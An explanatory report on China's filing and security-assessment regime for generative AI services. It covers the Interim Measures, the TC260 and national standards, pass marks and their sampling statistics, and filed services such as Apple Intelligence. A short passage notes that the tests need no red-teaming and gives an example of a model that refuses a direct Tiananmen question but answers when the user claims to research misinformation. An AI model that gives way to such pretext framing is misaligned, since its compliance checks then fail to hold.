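# China's filing system for generative AI services

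## What the filing requirement is and where it came from

Generative AI filing is the procedure a company must complete before offering a chatbot, an image generator or a similar service to the public in mainland China. It dates from August 2023. The company tests its model, writes up the results in a security assessment and submits the papers to its provincial cyberspace office. That office examines them and forwards them to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

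The filing requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which seven government agencies issued in July 2023. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that Chinese regulations do not define. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found that, in practice, the requirement covers every AI service open to the public.

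### Filing, registration and algorithm filing

The Chinese word for filing, 备案 (bei'an), also refers to an older and easier procedure for algorithms, and English accounts often treat the two as one. Algorithm filing began in 2022 for recommendation systems and now also covers content-generating algorithms. Registration (登记, dengji) is a local procedure for an application that directly calls a model with a filing number, usually through a programming interface. The table draws on the CAC notice, Pi and colleagues, and the Guangzhou city government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

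| | Filing | Registration | Algorithm filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC | The local cyberspace office | Cyberspace officials, through the CAC's online system |
| What the company submits | Company and product details, an extended security self-assessment, the service agreement, data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions | A streamlined application, mainly for the record | Company and product details, a description of the algorithm, a self-assessment, a short text for publication |
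| How officials review it | Several rounds of consultation and testing, partly offline | No prior review of substance | A procedural check |
| Number issued | Filing number | Launch number (上线编号) | A separate algorithm filing number |

A company that launches a chatbot on its own model needs both the generative AI filing and the algorithm filing. The two filings have separate lists, and their totals are not comparable. In November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the algorithm registry. About 87 per cent of the entries concerned generative AI.

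### The algorithm registry, 2022

Chinese authorities kept registers of this kind long before AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that officials keep records of building projects, published books and even the colours of cars. The applicant usually supplies a name and a few facts, and the process is officially not licensing.

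This tradition came to include algorithms through a dispute over the news app Toutiao. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns the app, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief because its algorithm simply matched readers with what interested them. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a rebuttal within the month, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In Sheehan's reading, the Party objected because it had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and now a program made the choice. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as matters for regulation.

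The resulting rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022 and created the registry. A provider that met the public-opinion test had ten working days *after* starting its service to enter the algorithm's name and type, its field of use and a self-assessment report. The CAC published the first batch of entries that August. The public saw only a brief, non-technical description of each algorithm. Sheehan found from screenshots in the CAC's user manual that companies also had to tell the CAC which training datasets they used and disclose any use of biometric or identity data.

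The idea's origin is less certain. The earliest public call Sheehan found for such a registry was in 2016, when the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed one after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. But during the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to a New York City directory that let citizens see which algorithms city agencies used. China's registry instead gives the government information about companies' algorithms.

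### Deep synthesis, January 2023

The CAC developed a second set of rules in parallel, after face-swapping videos spread online in 2019. Officials first used the word "deepfakes". In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, argued that the word stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term and a much wider scope that included AI-generated text. Sheehan suspects that Tencent's report may have partly backfired, since regulators had focused on faked faces until then.

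The agencies signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rules came into force on 10 January 2023. As written, they covered chatbots. They extended algorithm filing to synthetic content and to "technical supporters", meaning firms that supply the technology to whoever runs the public service.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC, acting alone, published draft rules specifically for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Asia Society, in *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, describes the draft as a "makeshift effort" to assert control over what language models produce. The CAC approved the Interim Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, six weeks later, according to the preamble to the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Six other agencies then consented, and the rules took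 effect on 15 August. The discussion below uses the China Law Translate version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

The drafters relaxed the accuracy requirement the most. The April draft required providers to ensure that generated content was "true and accurate". Language models can generate false statements, and Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle. Under Article 4 of the final text, providers must take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to increase accuracy and reliability. A false answer is therefore no longer a breach in itself, though the same article still bans "fake and harmful information".

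The requirement for training data changed in the same way. The draft required the data to be "true and accurate", while Article 7 of the final version requires providers to take effective measures to improve its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 7 still binds providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, therefore goes too far in reading the change as one from obligations to guidelines.

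The Interim Measures narrowed the scope of the rules. Article 2 covers only services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. In the commentary *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, attribute the exemption to public comments. They say it greatly reduces compliance work while a model is in development and eases the worries of businesses that use one internally.

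Penalties also became lighter. Article 20 of the draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws did not cover. Article 21 of the final text sets no fine itself and refers to existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a case, officials may issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

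The redrafting left small firms, at least, worse off in one way. The deep synthesis rules had distinguished companies that run a service from those that supply the technology, but under the Interim Measures both are "providers". As Pi pointed out, a firm that only plugs someone else's model into its app therefore takes on duties about algorithm design and training data that it cannot carry out. The lighter registration track that developed later eases part of this problem.

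Sheehan doesn't single out an agency or company that pushed for the softer text, but does describe how such rules are made. A CAC bureau drafts a rule with outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred of them, and circulates it to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. After public comment, the ministries review the rule again, and those that co-sign it can make their own demands. The antitrust regulator appears to have added a clause on monopolies to the recommendation rules this way. Sheehan says the 2023 changes involved "intense intellectual debate and bureaucratic wrangling" at a time when the state was reconsidering how to balance political security against AI development. The list of signatories is consistent with this account. The CAC, which mainly regulates online content, wrote the draft alone, while the final text also needed the consent of the state planning commission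 and the ministries of science, education and industry, which have reasons to want the technology to spread. This evidence is circumstantial, and it is also compatible with the lawyers' emphasis on public comments.

### What Article 17 requires

The filing is supposed to rest on Article 17 of the Interim Measures. That article is one sentence long and requires providers that meet the public-opinion test to "carry out security assessments in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to complete algorithm filing under the 2022 recommendation rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), a lawyers' analysis written in the month the Interim Measures took effect, describes those two duties as the core of the regime.

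Article 17 does not mention a separate filing for models, an official test, or approval before launch. The provider carries out the assessment. The algorithm filing in Article 17 is the one that companies could complete ten working days after opening for business.

The more demanding procedure developed from how officials handled filings. According to Sheehan, regulators in 2023 began accepting filings only once they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure. They first did this through informal exchanges with each company, and a national standards committee later issued technical criteria. Pi and colleagues describe the result as a de facto dual system. They find that algorithm filing has a clear basis in the CAC's manual, but the offline part of model filing, with its repeated consultations and tests, has no explicit legal basis. Guangzhou's guide shows how local officials deal with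 this gap. It defines large-model filing as separate from algorithm filing but cites Article 17, which provides only for algorithm filing.

The text gives the CAC some support. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. It also requires "relevant bodies and personnel participating in security assessments" to keep secrets they learn in that work. That wording makes little sense if the company carries out the assessment alone, so the drafters probably expected outsiders to take part. Even so, a duty of confidentiality is weak support for a power to keep a product off the market.

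### Is the filing a licence?

There is a case for calling the filing a licence. A licence is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity, from an authority that examines the application and may refuse it. A generative AI company needs its filing number before launch. Pi and colleagues state that deployment without one is illegal, and some app stores will not list an app that lacks one. Officials examine the substance of the application, since they consult with the company and test the model. They can also refuse it, if only by never accepting the papers. If all of this is right, the filing works as a licence under another name.

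Calling the requirement a "filing" rather than a licence has legal consequences. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry-level rule such as the Interim Measures cannot create a licence. Only a statute, a State Council regulation or, within limits, local legislation can. The law also gives licence applicants guarantees that a company making a filing cannot invoke: a decision by a set deadline, written reasons for a refusal and the right to challenge it.

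Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether filing is a form of approval. Li Wenlong of Zhejiang University's law school and two co-authors class the Chinese system as "pre-market approval" in their comparison with Britain. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), Liu Tianlong of Southwest University of Political Science and Law acknowledges that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed and argues for treating it as an "administrative fact". On that view, filing gives officials information but does not itself grant a right to operate. Article 23 of the Interim Measures gives this view some textual support, because it deals separately with administrative permits and requires them only where laws or administrative regulations already do.

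Liu's argument concerns algorithm filing, where it is persuasive because a form that can be submitted after launch and gets a procedural check is a record. The argument does not carry over to model filing, where the evidence favours Li and colleagues. Their weakest evidence, though it seems the most vivid, is a leading app store's removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023. The store told developers that they lacked a required licence, but Xie and Zhao's account shows that it was invoking the deep synthesis rules and a permit from the industry ministry. The Interim Measures did not come into force until two weeks later.

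### The proposed AI Law

A national statute could settle the question, and China has been preparing one since at least 2023, when the State Council's legislative plan included a draft AI law. In July 2026 the state planning commission promised to speed up work on the law, IT Home reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The *People's Daily* list of bills before the national legislature's standing committee in August, *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), included none on AI. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the planning commission, spoke of accelerating "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

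Wang's remarks, as reported by Caixin, covered data, computing power, algorithms and safety standards across the life cycle of AI, but did not mention filing. In October 2026, scholars at Zhejiang University released their own proposed text, which has no official standing. The filing procedure is based on Article 17 for now. Because a statute can create a licence, the eventual law could turn the model filing into an open permit system with deadlines and appeals, or could limit it to record-keeping.

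## The security assessment a model must pass

To obtain a filing number, a company must show that its model seldom produces banned content and that it collected its training data according to the rules. The criteria first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, that is usually called TC260-003. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

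The T in the standard's number means that it is recommended and not legally binding. Pi and colleagues say it is the benchmark for filing a model in practice. The two documents share almost all their figures.

### From application to filing number

A company first contacts its provincial cyberspace office and receives the filing form, according to Guangzhou's guide. It then runs its own assessment and prepares the papers already listed, along with a privacy policy. It also supplies test accounts for the model both with and without the company's content filters.

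If the provincial office finds problems in the papers or when it tests the model, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model and submits again. The CAC then reviews the papers a second time and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails at this stage has to file again.

Only a city government's guidance sets out these steps in writing. Article 17 requires the assessment, and TC260-003 adds that providers should submit the report when they file. No published rule covers the officials' own tests, including which questions they ask or what score they expect. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify the submissions and are unsure whether the authorities can check so much detail.

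The technology company NetEase reports that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the written criteria require, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk. NetEase recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions where the criteria require 2,000, and refusing 97 per cent of forbidden questions where they require 95. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the process sound demanding.

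A company can miss a target and still pass. Under TC260-003, the assessor marks each provision in the report as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". Where a company does not conform, it can show that another measure works equally well or describe how it plans to comply. The overall conclusion is then that the company partially meets the requirements, and officials decide whether that is enough. Three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of the assessment. TC260-003 also lets companies hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders cited by Bit Wise said that almost none did.

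The company must assess the model again after an "important" update. Neither document defines "important".

### The 31 risks

Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to national security or the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other content banned by law |
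| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and counselling |

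The company builds its tests around this list. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. To test the model's answers, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

The requirements focus on the first two groups of risks. Only these groups need keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second. In the 2,000-question bank, each of the 17 risks in these groups needs at least 50 questions, while each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums determine the subjects of 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern politics, public order or discrimination. The company can choose the subjects of the rest, as long as they relate to the 31 risks.

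### The pass marks

TC260 set the following minimum samples and limits.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 answered |
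| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Because the tests use samples, passing depends partly on luck. If a model refuses a share *p* of all the questions it ought to refuse, and each question is an independent trial, the chance that it answers at most 15 out of 300 is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 15, of C(300, *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*^(300 − *k*). A model with an overall refusal rate of 95 per cent, the pass mark, has about a 57 per cent chance of passing. The chance is about 10 per cent at a refusal rate of 93 per cent and about 98 per cent at a rate of 97 per cent.

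NetEase's advice therefore makes sense even if no province has raised the pass mark, because a company needs a model with a true score of about 97 per cent to be confident of measuring at least 95 per cent. If a province requires a measured 97 per cent, the same model passes only about 59 per cent of the time.

The manual check of training data uses a larger sample, so it distinguishes acceptable datasets from unacceptable ones much more reliably. A dataset in which 5 per cent of the items are unacceptable, one percentage point over the limit, passes about 0.2 per cent of the time.

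A model can also pass overall while failing completely on one subject. For example, a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse may contain only 20 on separatism. A model that answers all 20 and refuses the other 480 would still pass about 95 per cent of the time, because a random draw of 300 questions contains about 12 of the 20, and the model is allowed to answer up to 15.

The company writes the questions itself, and TC260-003 sets no limit on how often it may retest. The questions can also be simple, since the tests don't require red-teaming (deliberately trying to trick a model into misbehaving), as Bit Wise points out. A model could refuse a direct question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and pass, yet answer when a user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. The officials' own tests could catch such failures, but nobody outside knows whether officials look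 for them.

### Political questions

"Core socialist values" is a Communist Party slogan, and the eight risks under it closely follow the content that Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans. AI companies elsewhere also restrict some of this content, such as terrorism and pornography. Other bans protect the state. A model may not harm the national image or incite people to overthrow the socialist system. Neither document explains where criticism of the government becomes harm to the national image. The company has to write its own procedure for judging answers, and officials may reject it.

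The bank of questions the model should answer is also largely political. It must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, nine of which concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. TC260 does not explain this choice. The likely reason is that a company could otherwise pass with a model that refuses all political questions. Such a model would be useless for schoolwork and would not give the Party's account of Chinese history.

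The model's answers on these subjects must also be acceptable, because the separate 2,000-question test covers harm to the national image. Together, the tests favor a model that talks about Chinese politics in officially acceptable terms. TC260-003 also required companies to check what users type so as to guide the model towards "positive" content. The national standard kept the check but removed the phrase about "positive" content.

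It is hard to tell how much of Chinese chatbots' political caution comes from the filing. Article 4 applies to public services whatever their filing status, and companies were censoring online content long before 2023. A refusal can also come from a filter outside the model. One reader of Bit Wise's article described DeepSeek's chatbot starting to answer a sensitive question and then deleting the answer, as such a filter would.

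The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so a company cannot meet it with a keyword blocker alone. If the filing has an effect of its own, it should therefore show in the model itself. Comparing the two test accounts would separate the model's behaviour from the filter's, but outside researchers don't have those accounts. They can run openly released models without the company's filters, but they could not tell whether the company trained a model to refuse in order to pass the filing or to comply with Article 4.

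### Training data

A company must check each source of training data before and after collecting from it. A source can be a website domain, a supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is "illegal or unhealthy", meaning it involves any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not use that source. It must then filter all the remaining data before training. The company may use foreign data in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data, but neither document gives a ratio.

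SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a companion standard numbered GB/T 45652, gives more detail. It requires several sources for each type of data, such as images or text in one language, and each source must supply at least 1 per cent of the data of that type. Read literally, this would allow at most 100 sources per type, which is unworkable for open-web text if every domain counts as a source. The standard's checklist includes a check for at least two sources, so the aim is probably to stop companies from adding a token second one.

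The copyright rules are mostly procedural. The company must put someone in charge of intellectual property, provide a channel for complaints and warn users about the risks of using generated content. It may not collect web pages whose owners have opted out through the robots protocol, a file listing pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. Under GB/T 45652, it may not train on data in which it has found an infringement.

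The main standard forbids copyright infringement but does not specify when training on a copyrighted work is an infringement. It is less strict than researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who translated it in May 2026, suggest. They describe it as keeping copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission.

Using personal information requires the person's consent or another legal ground, and using sensitive personal information requires separate consent or another legal ground. SAMR's Chinese original clearly gives these as alternatives, but CSET's translation has "and" instead of "or" in the main clause, which would make the rule much stricter. The assessor draws at least 4,000 items, and every item with personal information must have a legal basis. If one item in a thousand contained personal information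 without a legal basis, the dataset would fail about 98 per cent of the time. In the check for banned content, a sample of 4,000 can pass with up to 160 bad items.

Companies that train models on what users type must let users opt out, and the setting must be within four clicks of the main screen.

### Annotators

Annotators write or grade example answers that a model learns from. The company must train and test them before they start, and no one may review their own annotations. The rules distinguish functional annotations, which teach the model to do tasks, from safety annotations, which teach it to respond safely. A reviewer must approve every safety annotation. Functional annotations need only a spot check of each batch, but if the check finds illegal or unhealthy content, the company must discard the whole batch.

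The second companion standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674, 2025), adds two roles, an arbitrator for disputed annotations and a supervisor. If more than 5 per cent of the safety annotations in a batch fail inspection, the company must discard the batch. Its worked examples avoid politics. In one, a user asks where to download pirated software, and the sample answer declines and cites copyright law. In another, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine, and the sample answer explains why one is physically impossible.

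GB/T 45674 recommends that safety annotations make up at least 3 per cent of the total, with at least 200 for each risk. The April 2024 draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), had proposed that they make up 30 per cent of the annotations used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular uses. Meeting the final figure costs companies far less. A company with 200 annotations for each of the 31 risks has 6,200 in total, which is enough to meet the 3 per cent share in a dataset of up to about 207,000 annotations.

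### What the national standard changed

Companies that have to meet the standard GB/T 45654-2025 helped to write it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

The national standard dropped several requirements in TC260-003. One required a company building on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that a company could still file such a model after enough fine-tuning. The national standard also omits a ban on training with information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, a duty to assess the supply of chips and software, and a passage on long-term dangers such as self-replicating AI.

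Other rules became more flexible. TC260-003 required measures such as suspending the service for a user who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, but companies now set and publish their own limits. The 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent pass mark for answers are in the main text of the national standard, but the list of risks, the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates are in appendices marked "for reference".

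The standard is stricter in some technical respects. The question banks must cover every language and medium the service offers, and the company must sample 4,000 items from each type of training data, whereas TC260-003 required 4,000 in total. Companies must also check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. New rules for models that run on a user's own device include a requirement for a security module that screens their output.

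### Labels on AI-generated content

Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content has also needed labels. SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) sets the technical rules and, unlike the standards above, is mandatory. It provides for explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are embedded in the file's data.

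Pi and colleagues report that the authorities added labelling to the existing filing procedures in 2025. The security assessment also covers labelling. Under SAMR's main standard, one of the five parts of the check on a model's output is whether images, videos and similar content carry the required labels. A company must satisfy all five, so an image generator whose pictures lack proper labels fails even if every picture is harmless.

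### How much officials can check

Officials have accounts on the service, so they can repeat the output tests themselves, but they depend largely on the company's records to check its training data. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that companies could use non-compliant data and conceal it. Neither claim is supported by a documented case, but both are plausible because inspecting a finished model does not reveal all of its training data.

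CSET (2025) doubts more generally that companies will follow the standards while they are rushing to release new models. It repeats this doubt about the stricter measures in its note on the 2026 translation, citing "cutthroat competition". CSET bases this judgement on companies' incentives and offers no data on compliance. The concern probably applies more to the data rules than to the output tests, which a company must pass before it can launch.

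CSET also criticises the standards body for publishing texts late. SAMR issued GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, but the full text did not appear on TC260's website until 30 June. In December, a month after the two companion standards took effect, CSET had still not found a public copy of either.

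## Who must file, what the lists show and how the rule is enforced

In practice, nearly every public service meets the public-opinion test, so hard cases usually depend on whether a company is offering a service at all and whether people in mainland China can use it.

### Hard cases

The Interim Measures exempt in-house tools, so a bank can give its staff a chatbot without filing. The exemption ends if the bank opens the chatbot to customers. In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian analysed the CAC's lists up to November 2025 and found seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks and five medical assistants from public hospitals.

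An app that calls a filed model without modifying it only needs to be registered. Guangzhou's guide applies the public-opinion test to these apps too. According to Qian, a company that installs an open model on its own servers without modifying it also only needs to register, but one that fine-tunes the model has to file. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that 109 of Beijing's 201 filed models in January 2026 were fine-tuned from models already on the list.

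A company that uses someone else's model must still assess its own service. In September 2026 the CAC publicised the case of a Jiangsu company whose two websites relayed users' questions to several companies' models. In its notice, the CAC faulted the company for skipping the security assessment and cited the Interim Measures. Local officials issued a warning and ordered corrections. The CAC did not say in the notice whether the underlying models had filing numbers.

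Publishing a model's weights (its numerical parameters) for anyone to download and run probably does not require a filing, although no rule says so explicitly. The Interim Measures cover services that generate content for the public, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. Anyone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in mainland China must file or register it.

DeepSeek publishes model weights and runs a public chatbot, and the chatbot brings it under the filing rule. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) confirms that DeepSeek was on the CAC's list by April 2025. Qian found that its V3 and R1 models share a single entry, which dates from the company's first filing. The entry therefore does not show whether officials tested R1 before DeepSeek released its weights in January 2025. Other companies that wanted to put R1 in their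 own public products needed their own numbers. Registrations jumped about three months after the release, and filings jumped about six months after it. Qian links these increases to a rush to use DeepSeek's model or compete with it.

During a 2026 campaign, regulators took down nine open-source datasets, but the CAC's published results include no action against model weights.

The Interim Measures apply based on where users are, so they cover a foreign model served from abroad if people in the mainland can use it. Article 20 requires the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that do not comply, which in practice means blocking them. OpenAI itself blocks mainland users. Chinese officials have mostly pursued intermediaries. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* reports that officials punished several website operators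 in the first half of 2024 for offering access to ChatGPT.

A Chinese product that relies on a foreign service can still apply, but is likely to face a stricter review. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, say this is because the CAC has no jurisdiction over foreign services, which often also lack the content controls that China requires. All four are lawyers at Fangda Partners, which advises foreign businesses in China.

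The Interim Measures make no exception for models that run on a phone, even though a user's question may never reach a company's server. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven on-device phone services. The July 2026 AI monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree lists them as Apple Intelligence and services from Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and Nubia. The CAC added three more in September and October.

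### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for writing, translation, photo editing and similar tasks. Apple launched it in the United States in 2024 but could not offer it in China until it had found a local partner and won regulators' approval, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026). Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies before choosing Alibaba.

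Apple filed through a Shanghai subsidiary. It completed the filing on 8 July 2026, a week before the CAC's announcement, according to Kuai Keji's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026). The filing number ends in 202506160057. The first eight of those digits look like a date, as do the corresponding digits in the number for Alibaba's Qwen model (20230901). If they are dates, Apple's application was in the system by June 2025, more than a year before Apple completed the filing.

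Apple then needed the industry ministry to update its phones' network licences. The ministry renewed the licence for Apple's foldable iPhone Duo on 29 September, and the new record included filing numbers for Apple's model and two Alibaba models, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, announced the approval on 15 October.

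Phoenix Tech's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) cites an August Reuters report that Apple had trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. Apple has also built Alibaba's Qwen into Siri and other features. According to Phoenix Tech's *苹果平板、笔记本电脑可以使用“Apple智能”了* (2026), users can pass some Siri requests to Qwen, ask it about photos and PDFs, or have it draft text.

Baidu's role is unclear. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) and *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) both name it as a partner. But the three filing numbers in the iPhone Duo's licence record belong to Apple and Alibaba, so the record does not support that claim.

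Apple's July filing covered only phones. On 9 November the Shanghai cyberspace office announced that Apple had also completed filing for tablets and laptops. This suggests that, at least for on-device services, a filing covers only particular types of device, not every device that runs the model.

The features had still not reached the general public in early December 2026. On 4 November, Apple released a test version to developers in China that included live translation, writing tools and photo clean-up. Apple did not plan to include the improved, AI-powered Siri in the first release. On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that the public version would arrive that month with iOS 27.3.

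The Interim Measures do not require a foreign company to have a Chinese partner to file, and Apple filed its own model through its own subsidiary. But Samsung, the other foreign company among the seven, also turned to a Chinese developer. Merits & Tree reports that several Samsung flagship phones will carry models from the Beijing start-up ModelBest. Two companies are too few to show a pattern, but their choices fit the Fangda lawyers' account of stricter review for products that depend on foreign services.

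### What the lists show

The first approvals came within weeks of the Interim Measures taking effect. On 31 August 2023 Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public, and several other developers, including SenseTime and Zhipu, launched theirs at about the same time. The CAC has published its list since April 2024.

The totals below come from the CAC's notice of November 2026 and from reports of earlier notices: MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures for December 2024 and August 2026 are each a later total minus the additions in between.

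| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations grew faster than filings in 2026. Local offices registered 46 apps in January and February and 224 in September and October. Over the same periods, new filings rose from 48 to 133. Registrations sped up after a national campaign targeting unfiled services began in April, so some companies may have registered apps that were already running. Better and cheaper models could also explain the increase, since they give more companies a reason to launch an app.

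Beijing has the most filings. *Beijing Daily* put its share at 30 per cent in January 2026, but Beijing's 201 models are only 27 per cent of the CAC's total for the end of 2025. Shanghai had 205 filed services by 9 September 2026, according to Jiemian's *上海市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or about 18 per cent of the national total at the end of August. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) gives a higher figure, but it came out five weeks before the city reached 205 filings, so its 211 services were probably registrations.

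Qian found that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang together accounted for over 80 per cent of the models and applications. These regions have more companies and skilled workers, and their local governments also pay companies to file. Dozens of cities offer one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The totals are a poor measure of technical progress because a company may file a minor model partly for the money.

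Beijing gives the clearest breakdown by purpose, classing 121 of its 201 models as general-purpose and 80 as specific to a sector such as education, government or manufacturing. Private companies dominate the national lists, though state bodies file too. Tongji University's civil engineering college has a model called CivilGPT, and a government information centre in Guangxi built one for the laws of China and its South-East Asian neighbours.

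### What the lists leave out

The lists include only services that filed successfully. The CAC does not publish how many applications it or the provincial offices rejected, or how many companies gave up. It also does not publish test results, so readers cannot tell a model that barely passed from one that passed easily.

Most new versions of a model are also missing from the lists. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot released a series of models in 2025, but Qian found that the lists still had only one entry each for Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to only one existing filing. Companies may be reporting updates to officials privately, but the public cannot tell which version officials examined.

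### Campaigns against AI services

The CAC enforces the rule mainly through campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), in which local offices and internet platforms spend several months searching for violations, including missing filings and harmful content.

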